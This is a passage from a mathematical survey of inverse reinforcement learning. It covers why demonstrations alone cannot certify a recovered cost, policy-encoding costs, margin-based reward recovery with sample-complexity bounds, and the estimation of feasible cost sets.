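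The first sum is small if the policies do well against the sequence of costs. The second is small if the costs, which are updated by a simple gradient rule, separate the learner from the expert almost as well as the true cost would. Neither condition requires $w_k$ to approach $w_{\text{true}}$. Once the learner's feature expectations match the expert's, the second sum stops growing whatever the weights are.

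The regret bound for the policies holds against any comparison policy, so the gap argument should give claim (b) for the average of the weights here too. "Proximal Point Imitation Learning" does not state this result. Its guarantees and experiment concern the learned policy, and its open questions are about using fewer expert trajectories and interactions with the environment. Kamoutsi, a co-author of the 2022 paper, returned to the recovered cost in 2024, in the work on randomised algorithms for continuous spaces.

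## Why demonstrations alone cannot certify a cost

A small saddle-point gap bounds the regret of the expert's policy and the learned policy, but not of any other policy that is near-optimal for the recovered cost. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Lazzati and colleagues consider three stricter requirements on the cost itself, such as that the expert's policy be its only optimal policy. They ask whether each would make it safe to give the learned reward to an ordinary planner, and reject all three.

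### Three requirements in a one-state problem

A problem with a single state is enough to show why demonstrations alone cannot certify a cost. At every step the agent chooses A, B or C, whose true costs are 0, 0.1 and 1, and the expert always chooses A. With only one state, a policy's occupancy measure is its action probabilities $(p_A,p_B,p_C)$, and its regret is $0.1\,p_B+p_C$. The learner knows everything except the true costs.

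A minimal requirement is that the expert be optimal for $\hat c$, which puts $\hat c$ in the feasible set. The cost $(0,1,0)$, listing A, B and C in order, meets this requirement. But C is also optimal for this cost, and a planner that breaks the tie by choosing C has regret 1, the largest possible.

One can exclude ties by requiring that the expert be the unique optimum, as happens in problems that also reward the agent for randomising. The cost $(0,1,0.01)$ meets this requirement, but it makes C only 0.01 worse than A, so a planner with a tolerance of 0.01 may return C, and the regret is again 1. For ε up to 0.01, the worst ε-optimal policy plays C with probability $100\,\varepsilon$, so the function $f$ in claim (c) is $f(\varepsilon)=100\,\varepsilon$. This function is zero at ε = 0, but uniqueness does not limit its slope. If τ replaces 0.01 in the cost, the slope is $1/\tau$, and τ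 can be arbitrarily small.

The last candidate requires only that the expert be ε-optimal for $\hat c$, which is claim (b). The cost $(0.01,1,0)$ satisfies this with ε = 0.01, but its only optimal policy is to play C, so even a perfect planner has regret 1. Relaxing the requirement could not help, because every feasible cost still meets it, including the ones that already failed.

### What non-compatibility measures

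The 0.01 in the last example is the non-compatibility of the cost, $\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E)$, which evaluates only the expert's policy. Swapping the last two entries gives $(0.01,0,1)$ and leaves the non-compatibility at 0.01, although the optimal action is now B, with a regret of only 0.1. Lazzati and colleagues accept this limitation as inherent in the problem. Watching the expert play A shows that A is good but not how B compares with C, so a measure of agreement with the demonstrations should not distinguish the two costs. Their algorithm CATY-IRL estimates the non-compatibility of any reward the user supplies, but it does not certify that the reward is safe to optimise.

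*Reward Compatibility* extends the definition to experts whose suboptimality lies in a known interval $[L,U]$. Non-compatibility is the distance from $\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi_E)$ to that interval. If the expert's suboptimality is known to be between 0.05 and 0.1, a cost that makes the expert exactly optimal has non-compatibility 0.05, because zero suboptimality is 0.05 below the interval.

Demonstrations alone may not determine even this number. It depends on the best achievable performance under $\hat c$, which in turn depends on where the actions the expert never takes would lead. In an example from *Reward Compatibility*, the expert's action leads from the start to a state with cost 1, and the expert never takes the other action. The expert is optimal if that other action leads to the same state, but suboptimal by 1 if it leads to a state with cost 0. The demonstrations are identical in both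 cases, however many there are, so the learner has to explore or settle for a best and a worst possible value.

Non-compatibility also depends on the scale of the cost. A reviewer of the 2024 paper asked why doubling a cost, which changes no preference, should make it count as a worse explanation. Lazzati and colleagues reply that people use MDPs in two ways. A tolerance of 0.01 has a definite meaning when the environment actually gives the agent a number, but a fixed tolerance means nothing when the number only represents preferences between trajectories. They therefore recommend comparing non-compatibilities only between costs on the same scale.

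Dividing $\Delta_{\hat c}(\pi)$ by the gap between the worst and the best policy under $\hat c$ puts costs on a common scale. Multiplying the cost by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves this ratio unchanged. Lazzati and colleagues showed that no useful measure can be unaffected by both changes, but their result covers functions of two performances, and this ratio uses three. Normalising still does not fix the problem with the unique-optimum requirement. Under the cost $(0,1,0.01)$, action B already sets the gap between worst and best at 1, so dividing by it leaves C only 0.01 worse than A.

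### No single cost is close to the truth for every policy

These costs were chosen to fail, and a better algorithm might avoid them. Proposition C.1 of Lazzati and colleagues puts a limit on what any algorithm can do. It uses the distance

$$d^{\text{all}}(\hat c,c)=\max_\pi\big|\rho_{\hat c}(\pi)-\rho_c(\pi)\big| ,$$

which is small only if the two costs assign nearly the same performance to every policy. That would be more than enough for planning. Suppose $d^{\text{all}}(\hat c,c_{\text{true}})\le\eta$, let $\pi$ be ε-optimal for $\hat c$, and let $\pi^\star$ be optimal for the true cost. Then

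$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)\le\rho_{\hat c}(\pi)+\eta\le\rho_{\hat c}(\pi^\star)+\varepsilon+\eta\le\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi^\star)+\varepsilon+2\eta ,$$

so claim (c) holds with $f(\varepsilon)=\varepsilon+2\eta$. According to the proposition, no algorithm that receives only the environment and the expert's policy can output one reward that is guaranteed, with high probability, to be this close to the true one. Both inputs are exact, so more data would not help.

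In the 2024 proof, whichever feasible reward the algorithm picks, the feasible set contains another at some positive distance, which may be the true one. *Reward Compatibility* gives a sharper version with an explicit constant. Take an environment in which some policy $\pi$ visits none of the expert's states. One feasible cost function assigns $\pi$ zero cost at every step, and another assigns it the maximum at every step, while the expert has zero cost under both. The cost of $\pi$ differs by 1 between the two, so by the triangle inequality any output is at least 1/2 away from one of them. (For $H$ undiscounted steps, the bound is $H/2$.) Randomising does not help, because no output can be less than 1/2 away from both, so for at least one of the two the algorithm fails at least half the time. In the one-state problem, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$ are such a pair.

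The cost that is 0 everywhere and the cost that is 1 everywhere prove the same bound in every environment. Both are feasible and they are at distance 1, yet every policy is optimal under both. So $d^{\text{all}}$ also counts differences that could never affect a decision, and the proposition rules out a much stronger guarantee than a planner needs.

In particular, it does not rule out claim (c). In the one-state problem, the estimate $\hat c=(0,1,1)$ is at distance 0.9 from the true cost $(0,0.1,1)$ because it overstates the cost of B. But an ε-optimal policy for $\hat c$ plays B and C with total probability at most ε, so its regret under the true cost is at most ε. This holds for every true cost between 0 and 1 that makes A optimal. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that someone who only wants an optimal policy needs only a reward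 with the same optimal policies as the true one. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that an arbitrary reward with small or zero non-compatibility is unsafe to optimise, which leaves open whether particular rewards are safe.

The proposition also does not cover learners with more information than this. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider experts who also value randomness in their actions, and recover the reward up to a constant from behaviour under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. The proposition is also consistent with the papers by Metelli and others that estimate the whole feasible set, even though their guarantees imply bounds on $d^{\text{all}}$. For each possible choice of value function $V$ and penalties $A$ in the formula for feasible costs, those algorithms return a cost close to the one with that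 $V$ and $A$. A user who knew the expert's $V$ and $A$ could pick out the right cost, but demonstrations do not reveal them.

### A sufficient condition

Demonstrations do carry some information about other policies, because any policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's performs nearly as well under every cost. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a learned reward is safe if all its ε-optimal policies have occupancy measures close to the expert's. One way to turn this into a checkable property is to require that $\hat c$ charge for distance from the expert at some rate $\kappa>0$:

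$$\rho_{\hat c}(\pi)-\rho_{\hat c}(\pi_E)\ \ge\ \kappa\,\|\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_E}\|_1\qquad\text{for every policy }\pi .$$

The right-hand side is never negative, so the expert is optimal for $\hat c$. If $\pi$ is ε-optimal for $\hat c$, the left-hand side is therefore at most ε, and $\|\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_E}\|_1\le\varepsilon/\kappa$. Hence

$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)-\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)=\langle c_{\text{true}},\,\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_E}\rangle\le\max|c_{\text{true}}|\cdot\|\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_E}\|_1\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\max|c_{\text{true}}| .$$

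This bounds the loss against the expert for every true cost at once and does not assume that the expert is optimal. For costs in $[0,1]$, the bound improves by a factor of two because both occupancy measures sum to one. Subtracting 1/2 from every entry of the true cost therefore does not change the inner product, and it leaves each entry at most 1/2 in absolute value.

The condition involves only $\hat c$, the environment and the expert's policy, all of which the learner may know. In a finite problem, it is enough to check deterministic policies. The left side minus the right side is a concave function of $\mu_\pi$, so it is smallest at a corner of the polytope of occupancy measures, and every corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so if each one whose occupancy measure differs from the expert's is strictly worse than the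 expert under $\hat c$, the smallest ratio of extra cost to distance is positive and can serve as κ. This is also why a unique optimum always gives a finite slope. Separation margins, which compare single actions, are a cruder but more convenient way to obtain such a constant.

In the one-state problem, the distance from the expert is $2(p_B+p_C)$. The best constant is $\kappa=0$ for $(0,1,0)$, 0.005 for $(0,1,0.01)$, and 0.5 for $(0,1,1)$, which is the maximum for costs in $[0,1]$. With the improved bound, $\kappa=0.005$ gives exactly the slope of 100 found earlier. The true cost $(0,0.1,1)$ has a $\kappa$ of only 0.05 because it assigns B a cost of just 0.1. By this criterion, $(0,1,1)$ is ten times safer to optimise than the true cost, even though it is wrong about B. That is reasonable if the learner cannot rule out that B is terrible, but it suggests that the criterion rewards imitation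 more than accuracy.

### A cost that merely encodes the expert's policy

The same trick works in any environment. Suppose the expert is deterministic and the learner knows its policy. Charge 1 for every action that differs from the expert's:

$$\hat c_E(s,a)=\mathbf 1\{a\ne\pi_E(s)\}.$$

The expert has zero cost under $\hat c_E$, and $\rho_{\hat c_E}(\pi)$ is the discounted fraction of steps on which $\pi$ departs from the expert. An ε-optimal policy therefore departs from the expert on at most a discounted fraction ε of steps.

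To see what these departures do to the true cost, let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted total of true costs when one follows the expert from $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be the same total when one first takes $a$ and then follows the expert. If we add up $c_{\text{true}}(s_t,a_t)+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$ along the path of $\pi$, with discounting, the $V$ terms telescope exactly as in potential shaping and leave only $-V(s_0)$. Taking expectations gives the performance difference lemma,

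$$\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)-\rho_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi_E)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big).$$

The bracket is zero wherever $\pi$ takes the expert's action and at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ elsewhere, since discounted costs in $[0,1]$ sum to at most that. The loss is therefore at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is claim (c) in the environment of the demonstrations for every true cost in $[0,1]$ that makes the expert optimal. The same argument in the other direction bounds any gain over the expert, so $\hat c_E$ satisfies the sufficient condition with $\kappa=(1-\gamma)/2$.

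The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ cannot be improved in general. Suppose one wrong action at the start costs 1 and leads to a ditch with no way out, where every further step also costs 1. A policy that makes this mistake and then acts as the expert would in the ditch has a cost of only $1-\gamma$ under $\hat c_E$, but its true loss is 1. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 therefore guarantees nothing, while a tolerance of 0.001 limits the loss to 0.1. The bound is better where mistakes are easy to undo. If a single departure from the expert's policy, followed by a return to it, never costs more than $b$, the loss is at most $b\,\varepsilon$.

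Related constructions appear elsewhere in the imitation literature. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) trains a policy to make few mistakes in the states it reaches itself, and gets a total cost that grows only linearly with the number of steps. $\hat c_E$ also counts departures along the learner's own path, so a single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ suffices. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, shows that imitating a deterministic expert reduces to reinforcement learning with one fixed reward, and bounds the distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. He also describes an earlier proposal to give a reward of 1 for state-action pairs on the expert's trajectories and 0 for all others, which does not require knowing what the expert would do off those trajectories. *A Strong Baseline for Batch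 Imitation Learning* (2023) uses data collected in advance, and converts a policy's shortfall on a constructed reward into regret against the expert under the true reward.

Ciosek shows that the reduction fails for stochastic experts. An expert who mixes A and B equally cannot be the unique optimum of any cost, because a cost that makes the mixture optimal also makes A alone optimal. This does not matter for regret if the expert is optimal, because every action it uses is then optimal under the true cost too. A cost that penalises only state-action pairs the expert never visits then gives the same bound of $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

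So a guarantee for the recovered cost in the original environment is easy to obtain but nearly worthless, since a planner that optimises $\hat c_E$ only returns the policy from which the learner built it. We can construct such a cost for any deterministic policy, even a senseless one, so the expert's optimality under $\hat c_E$ is no evidence about what the expert wants.

Learners can end up with costs of this kind without being designed to. When the only data come from a deterministic expert, a cautious learner may keep only the rewards that make the expert optimal under every transition law consistent with the data. Because an untried action might lead to a future at least as good as the expert's, these rewards must make the expert's action the best one for immediate reward in every state the expert visits. *Reward Compatibility* calls this a "bitter lesson", and notes that tolerating some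 non-compatibility lets other rewards back in but increases the error.

### Asking for more than imitation

A more informative cost cannot satisfy the same guarantee if the environment stays the same and the true cost may be any feasible one. The encoding cost $\hat c_E$ is itself feasible, so it might be the true cost. If $\hat c$ satisfies claim (c) for every feasible cost, each of its ε-optimal policies must therefore have a regret of at most $f(\varepsilon)$ under $\hat c_E$. Such a policy is a near-copy of the expert, departing from it on at most a fraction $f(\varepsilon)$ of steps. For deterministic experts, then, Lazzati and colleagues' condition that near-optimal policies stay close to the expert is necessary, up to constants, as well as sufficient. A useful theorem must either let the environment change or restrict which feasible costs could be the true one.

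Changing the environment is the obvious choice. In Viano and colleagues' gridworld with swapped actions, optimising $\hat c_E$ would reproduce the expert's old policy, which does badly there. Their recovered cost did better, so it contained information that $\hat c_E$ lacks. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) similarly notes that some work could ignore the ambiguity of the reward because it did no harm in the intended application, but that it became a problem once people put the recovered reward to other uses, such as transfer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats this systematically by asking which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged and which leave the result of the later task unchanged. Ambiguity is harmless when every change that preserves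 the data also preserves that result.

Transfer can fail even when the dynamics stay the same. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (2022) studies learners who receive a multiple of the charge $\hat c_E$ as feedback but must choose from a restricted class of policies. In one of its constructions, the class contains only "always left" and "always right", while the expert needs both actions. Any learner confined to the class then does worse than the best policy in it by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the one-state problem, if A becomes unavailable, the cost $(0,1,1)$ leaves B and C tied, though the true cost of one is ten times that of the other. No algorithm could do better from the demonstrations, because $(0,1,0.1)$ is as feasible as $(0,0.1,1)$.

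The other solution is to narrow the set of possible true costs. If the learner knew from another source that B costs at most 0.1, it could output $(0,0,1)$. The regret of an ε-optimal policy would be at most $0.1+0.9\,\varepsilon$, and a planner without access to A would correctly choose B. Several demonstrators can also narrow the set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* turns each demonstrator's declared level of suboptimality into a linear constraint and intersects these constraints, but it still needs extra rules to choose among the remaining rewards.

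Viano and colleagues restrict costs to weighted sums of known features. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the encoding cost belongs to this class after rescaling, so for a known deterministic expert, a cost with guarantee (c) exists and can be found without running their algorithm. Rescaling makes $f$ steeper. In a 5×5 grid with four actions, $\hat c_E$ has 75 entries equal to 1, so fitting the weights into the unit ball multiplies the slope of $f$ by $\sqrt{75}\approx 8.7$, and making them sum to one multiplies it by 75. If many pairs share a few features, the encoding cost will usually lie outside the class, and it is no longer obvious that a safe cost exists. In both cases, their open problem is about the cost that their own algorithm computes.

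Assumptions about how the expert errs can narrow the set of possible costs, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) conclude in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot supply the normative assumptions needed. They prove that if an agent's rationality is unknown, its policy does not uniquely determine a reward and a way of planning for that reward. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because simplicity cannot separate the true split between reward and planning from others that lead to high regret. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't solve it either.

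## Finite problems with a known expert and a separation margin

If the cost may depend on actions, the policy-encoding cost satisfies claim (c) without any learning. This doesn't work when the cost depends only on the state, as in Ng and Russell's basic version. A state-only cost can discourage an action only through the states it leads to, so making the expert's policy the only optimal one may be hard or impossible. In 2019, Komanduru and Honorio showed how to compute a state-only cost when the learner knows the expert's policy but has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. They believed theirs was the first IRL algorithm with a formal guarantee for the recovered reward.

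### Every deviation gives a half-space

Let there be $n$ states and $k$ actions, with $a_1$ again standing for the expert's action in every state. For each state $i$ and each other action $a$, define the row vector

$$g_{a,i}=\big(P_a(i)-P_{a_1}(i)\big)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}.$$

Taking $a$ once in state $i$ and then following the expert raises the total discounted cost by $\gamma\,g_{a,i}c$. Ng and Russell's condition is therefore that $g_{a,i}c\ge 0$ for every $a$ and $i$. Each inequality defines a half-space of costs bounded by a hyperplane through the origin, and the feasible set is the intersection of these $n(k-1)$ half-spaces.

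Komanduru and Honorio also take the reverse view, treating the vectors $g_{a,i}$ as points and the cost as the direction of a hyperplane that must have all the points on one side. The outcome depends on where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of the points, the smallest convex set containing them. If the origin is outside the hull, infinitely many costs make the expert strictly better than every deviation. If it is on the boundary, some costs make the expert optimal, but always with a tie. If it is inside, they conclude that no nonzero reward explains the expert. This last conclusion needs a small correction, because a constant cost always makes the expert optimal. The rows of a transition matrix sum to one, so the entries of each $g_{a,i}$ sum to zero, and "inside" only makes sense within the subspace of such vectors. The classification is then correct for non-constant costs.

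Multiplying all the points by an invertible matrix does not change whether their hull contains the origin. Whether a strict solution exists therefore depends only on the differences $P_a(i)-P_{a_1}(i)$, not on γ. For example, with two states, two actions ("stay" and "switch") and an expert who always stays, the two differences are $(-1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, and the origin is halfway between them. No state-only cost makes this expert strictly optimal, because if one state had a lower cost, switching out of the other would be better than staying there.

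### Choosing the cost with the widest margin

Komanduru and Honorio assume β-strict separability, which means that some cost $c^\star$ satisfies

$$\|c^\star\|_1=\sum_s|c^\star(s)|=1,\qquad g_{a,i}\,c^\star\ge\beta>0\quad\text{for every }i\text{ and every }a\ne a_1 .$$

The algorithm replaces the transition probabilities with observed frequencies, computes estimates $\hat g_{a,i}$, and solves the linear program

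$$\min_c\ \|c\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat g_{a,i}\,c\ge 1\ \text{ for every }i\text{ and every }a\neq a_1 .$$

The zero cost violates the constraints. Rescaling the smallest cost with margin one gives the cost of size one with the largest margin. Finding this cost is a one-class support vector machine problem, a standard method for separating a set of points from the origin by the widest possible gap. Measuring size by the sum of absolute values (L1 regularisation) favours costs that are zero in many states.

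Earlier IRL work also used margins. Ng and Russell's program maximises the sum over states of the gap between the expert's action and the next best one, but it allows the gap in any one state to be zero, and a small estimation error can then make that gap negative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* reports that Ratliff and colleagues introduced a margin between whole policies in 2006. For its own margin, it requires positive slack in Bellman's inequality at every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits.

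The earlier problem with options A, B and C shows which cost a margin selects. The options become three states, each with an action that leads to it from any state, and the expert always chooses A. The program requires B and C each to cost at least 1 more than A, and its unique solution is $(-1,0,0)$. Adding 1 to every entry gives $(0,1,1)$, which was the safest cost under the condition with constant κ.

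### Why a margin absorbs estimation error

Let ξ be the largest error in any entry of any $\hat g_{a,i}$. Since $\|c^\star\|_1=1$, replacing $g$ with $\hat g$ lowers the margin of $c^\star$ by at most ξ. The rescaled cost $c^\star/(\beta-\xi)$ therefore satisfies the estimated constraints. The program's solution $\hat c$ is at least as small, so $\|\hat c\|_1\le 1/(\beta-\xi)$. Returning to the true dynamics loses at most another $\xi\|\hat c\|_1$:

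$$g_{a,i}\,\hat c\ \ge\ 1-\xi\|\hat c\|_1\ \ge\ \frac{\beta-2\xi}{\beta-\xi}.$$

The inequalities thus hold strictly under the true dynamics whenever $\xi<\beta/2$. If we rescale $\hat c$ to size one, its true margin is at least $\beta-2\xi$.

It remains to make ξ small. Suppose every estimated transition probability is within $u$ of the truth. The entries of a row can then be off by $nu$ in total, and each further step adds this much to the error in the multi-step transition probabilities. Summing over steps with discounting gives $\xi\le 2uE$, where the factor $E=\frac{1-\gamma+n\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$ describes how much the errors build up. Since $u$ shrinks like one over the square root of the number of samples $m$, the theorem requires

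$$m\ \ge\ \frac{64\,E^2}{\alpha\beta^2}\,\log\frac{4nk}{\delta}$$

for success with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here α is a lower bound on the probability of reaching any given state from the starting state in one step.

Komanduru and Honorio summarise this as order $n^2\log(nk)$ in the first version of their paper. In the published version, they replace $n$ in the factor $E$ with $d$, the largest number of nonzero entries in any row of a transition matrix, which gives $d^2\log(nk)$. Both summaries leave out α, which cannot exceed $1/n$, so for fixed β and γ the requirement grows at least as fast as $n\,d^2\log(nk)$. Metelli and colleagues call the reachability assumption demanding. Read literally, the assumption also gives the starting state's row $n$ nonzero entries, which makes $d=n$. Replacing $n$ with $d$ therefore helps only if the starting state is random and can be any state.

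The factor $d^2$ seems to be an artifact of the proof. Let $N=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}$, and let $\hat N$ be its estimate. Then $\hat N-N=\gamma\hat N(\hat P_{a_1}-P_{a_1})N$, and the columns of $N$ do not depend on the data. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the error of an average of bounded samples, therefore applies to each entry of $(\hat P_a-P_a)N$, so there is no need to add up errors over next states. With $\frac{8}{\beta^2(1-\gamma)^4}\log\frac{2n^2k}{\delta}$ samples from every state-action pair, ξ is at most $\beta/2$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, however many next states there are.

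The dependence on β is harder to avoid, and β can be tiny. Komanduru and Honorio tested the method on random problems with five states and five actions, and with seven of each, where β was about 0.0032 and γ was 0.1. For the smaller problems, with δ = 0.05 and all starting states equally likely, the theorem requires about 710 million samples. In the experiments, the method recovered a correct reward in almost every trial once the number of samples was of order $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$. Ng and Russell's program, two Bayesian-style methods and an apprenticeship-learning method did far worse. However, a reward counted as correct only if it satisfied the Bellman inequalities exactly, which apprenticeship learning does not aim for. Also, with γ = 0.1 the agent gives little weight to future rewards.

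The recovered cost is correct whenever $\|\hat c\|_1<1/\xi$, by the first half of the displayed inequality. A user can check this condition without knowing β by computing both sides from the data and the confidence bound.

### From a unique optimum to near-optimal policies

As stated, the sample-complexity theorem guarantees only $g_{a,i}\hat c\ge 0$, which the zero cost also satisfies. A strict inequality needs more data. For example, aiming for $\xi\le\beta/3$ instead of $\beta/2$ takes 9/4 as many samples and gives the rescaled cost a true margin of at least $\beta/3$. The expert's action is then the only optimal one in every state, so no other policy is optimal from every state.

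When costs may depend on actions, it is easy to find one for which only the expert's behaviour is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* proves that, for a deterministic expert, any reward in the relative interior of the feasible set makes only the expert's occupancy measure optimal. But such a reward can lie arbitrarily close to the set's edge, as the cost $(0,1,0.01)$ did in the one-state problem. A margin keeps the recovered cost away from the edge, and so also constrains policies that are only near-optimal for that cost.

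To see this, rescale $\hat c$ to size one and call the result $\bar c$. Its entries differ by at most 1, so adding a constant brings them into $[0,1]$ without affecting any gap. Each departure from the expert raises the total cost under $\bar c$ by at least $\gamma(\beta-2\xi)$. Now apply the performance difference lemma, which *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) credits to Kakade and Langford. If $x_\pi$ is the discounted fraction of steps on which π departs from the expert, then

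$$\rho_{\bar c}(\pi)-\rho_{\bar c}(\pi_E)\ \ge\ \gamma(\beta-2\xi)\,x_\pi .$$

An ε-optimal policy for $\bar c$ therefore has $x_\pi\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma(\beta-2\xi)}$. Under a true cost in $[0,1]$ that depends only on the state, a departure leaves the current cost unchanged and raises the later total by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying the two bounds gives

$$\Delta_{c_{\text{true}}}(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(\beta-2\xi)} .$$

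This bound establishes claim (c) in the environment of the demonstrations, for every near-optimal policy and every state-only true cost that makes the expert optimal. Komanduru and Honorio's theorem states only the Bellman inequalities, but the bound follows from their proof. It can be very loose. In their experiments, a true margin of $\beta/3$ would give a slope of about 1,040, so the bound would be informative only for planners with a tolerance below 0.001.

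### A two-state example

Suppose $a_1$ leads to state $G$ with probability 0.9 and $a_2$ leads there with probability 0.1, whatever the current state, and otherwise the agent ends up in $B$. Let γ = 0.9. With $G$ listed before $B$, both vectors $g$ equal $(-0.8,0.8)$, so the widest margin is β = 0.8. Now suppose the probabilities estimated from data are 0.85 and 0.2. The estimated vectors are $(-0.65,0.65)$, and ξ = 0.15. The program requires $B$ to cost at least $1/0.65\approx1.54$ more than $G$, and one solution is $(0,1.54)$. This solution passes the check because 1.54 is less than $1/\xi\approx 6.7$.

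Rescaling gives $\bar c=(0,1)$, with a guaranteed margin of 0.5 and an actual margin of 0.8. The regret bound is $20\,\varepsilon$ using the guaranteed margin and $12.5\,\varepsilon$ using the actual margin. The regret itself is never more than $\varepsilon$, because every state-only cost in $[0,1]$ that makes this expert optimal is a scaled-down and shifted copy of $\bar c$. The bound is larger because it allows for mistakes that incur the maximum cost at every later step, whereas here the next action undoes them.

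Now let $a_2$ lead to $G$ with probability 0.88, which reduces β to 0.02. Estimates of 0.885 for $a_1$ and 0.895 for $a_2$ are off by only 0.015, but they reverse the order of the two actions. The program then makes $G$ cost 100 more than $B$, and a planner that optimises this cost always plays $a_2$. The check detects the error, because ξ = 0.03 and 100 is greater than 33. The regret here is small, at most 0.018, because the two actions are nearly equivalent.

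### How much data any method needs

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) proves that a learner who sees one trajectory fails to find a correct reward at least half the time unless the trajectory's length is at least of order $n\log n$. Komanduru and Honorio build a family of problems with two actions. The expert's action always leads to a uniformly random state, and the other action differs from it slightly, in a different way in each problem. They choose the differences so that each problem's reward fails in all the others, so finding a correct reward amounts to identifying the problem. Fano's inequality limits how well any estimator can do this when the problems generate similar data.

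In this construction β shrinks like $n^{-3/2}$, so the result cannot be compared directly with an upper bound for fixed β. The more general form of the lower bound is of order $\log n/(n^2\beta^2)$. The upper bound of order $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$ is larger by a factor of about $n^4$, even without the factor $1/\alpha$. The lower bound is also weak in absolute terms, since for 100 states the explicit formula rules out reliable success only for trajectories of up to about 47 steps.

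### A continuum of states

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (Dexter, Bello and Honorio, 2021) extends the method to states in the interval $[-1,1]$, again with finitely many actions and a known policy. Each transition density is a weighted sum of products of basis functions, such as sines and cosines, and the reward is a weighted sum of the same functions. The learner estimates the first $K\times K$ coefficients of each density from sampled transitions and minimises the L1 norm of the reward's coefficients.

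There are now infinitely many Bellman inequalities, so the program imposes them only on a grid with a point within distance $h$ of every state. If the gap between the expert's action and another one changes with the state at a rate of at most $L$, it can fall by at most $hL$ between a grid point and the states nearest to it. The margin $\beta$ must therefore cover this loss as well as the estimation error. About $\frac{K^2}{(\beta-hL)^2}\log\frac K\delta$ samples suffice when $\beta>hL$, the coefficients of the transition densities are small enough relative to $1/\gamma$, and those beyond the first $K$ are negligible. For the sine and cosine basis, a bound on a sixth-order mixed derivative of the transition densities guarantees the conditions on the coefficients.

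Strict optimality at every state is a severe requirement on a continuum, although Dexter and colleagues say that separability does not reduce the applicability of their algorithm, since any problem with a strictly optimal solution has some positive β. If the expert switches from one action to another at some point, and the transition densities vary continuously with the state, the two actions must be equally good there. Relabelling the expert's action as $a_1$ is harmless in a finite problem, but here it turns the switch into a jump in the transition density, which the smoothness conditions exclude. The theorem thus mainly covers experts who take the same action everywhere. The grid also grows exponentially with the dimension, unless the state splits into small components that evolve independently, in which case one can solve each component separately and add up the rewards.

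### What the margin does not cover

For problems where no strict margin exists, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) softens the constraints, letting each gap fall short of one unit by a slack that the objective penalises. This program always has a solution, but the expert's action is no longer optimal wherever the slack is greater than one. The zero cost is also admissible again, with a slack of one everywhere, so a low penalty on slack pushes the solution towards it.

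The learner must also know what the expert does in every state, because the expert's action determines the direction of each inequality. *Reward Compatibility* shows that any learner that reliably finds a correct reward must, in the worst case, query the expert at least as many times as there are states, even if the transition probabilities have a simple linear structure. The proof uses an expert who takes $a_1$ everywhere except possibly in one unknown state.

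The vectors $g_{a,i}$ are specific to one environment's dynamics. A small change in those dynamics acts like extra estimation error, so the expert's old policy stays optimal under a recovered cost with a wide margin. The true cost may have a much narrower margin, and a different policy may be optimal under it after the same change. Near-optimality under the recovered cost then guarantees only that the agent imitates what the expert did before the change.

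## Estimating the whole set of costs that explain the expert

Any rule that picks one cost from the feasible set, such as taking the widest margin, adds an assumption that is not in the demonstrations. In 2021, Metelli and coauthors therefore proposed estimating the whole feasible set and leaving the choice to the user. More data reduces a learner's uncertainty about which costs explain the expert, but even unlimited data does not reveal which of them is the true one. Set estimation addresses only the first uncertainty, and researchers now know quite precisely how much data it takes. Their bounds can look like guarantees for a recovered cost, so it is important to state exactly what they establish.

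### One cost for each pair of functions

Most of this work uses problems with $H$ steps, no discounting and costs between −1 and 1. Policies, costs and transition probabilities may change from step to step, and $\rho_c(\pi)$ now stands for the expected total cost over all $H$ steps. The explicit formula for feasible costs becomes

$$c_h(s,a)=A_h(s,a)\,\mathbf 1\{\pi^E_h(a|s)=0\}+V_h(s)-\sum_{s'}P_h(s'|s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'),\qquad A_h\ge 0,\quad V_{H+1}=0.$$

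Here $V_h(s)$ is the expected total cost of following the expert from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards. The penalty $A_h(s,a)$ is how much this total rises if the agent takes the unused action $a$ once and then follows the expert.

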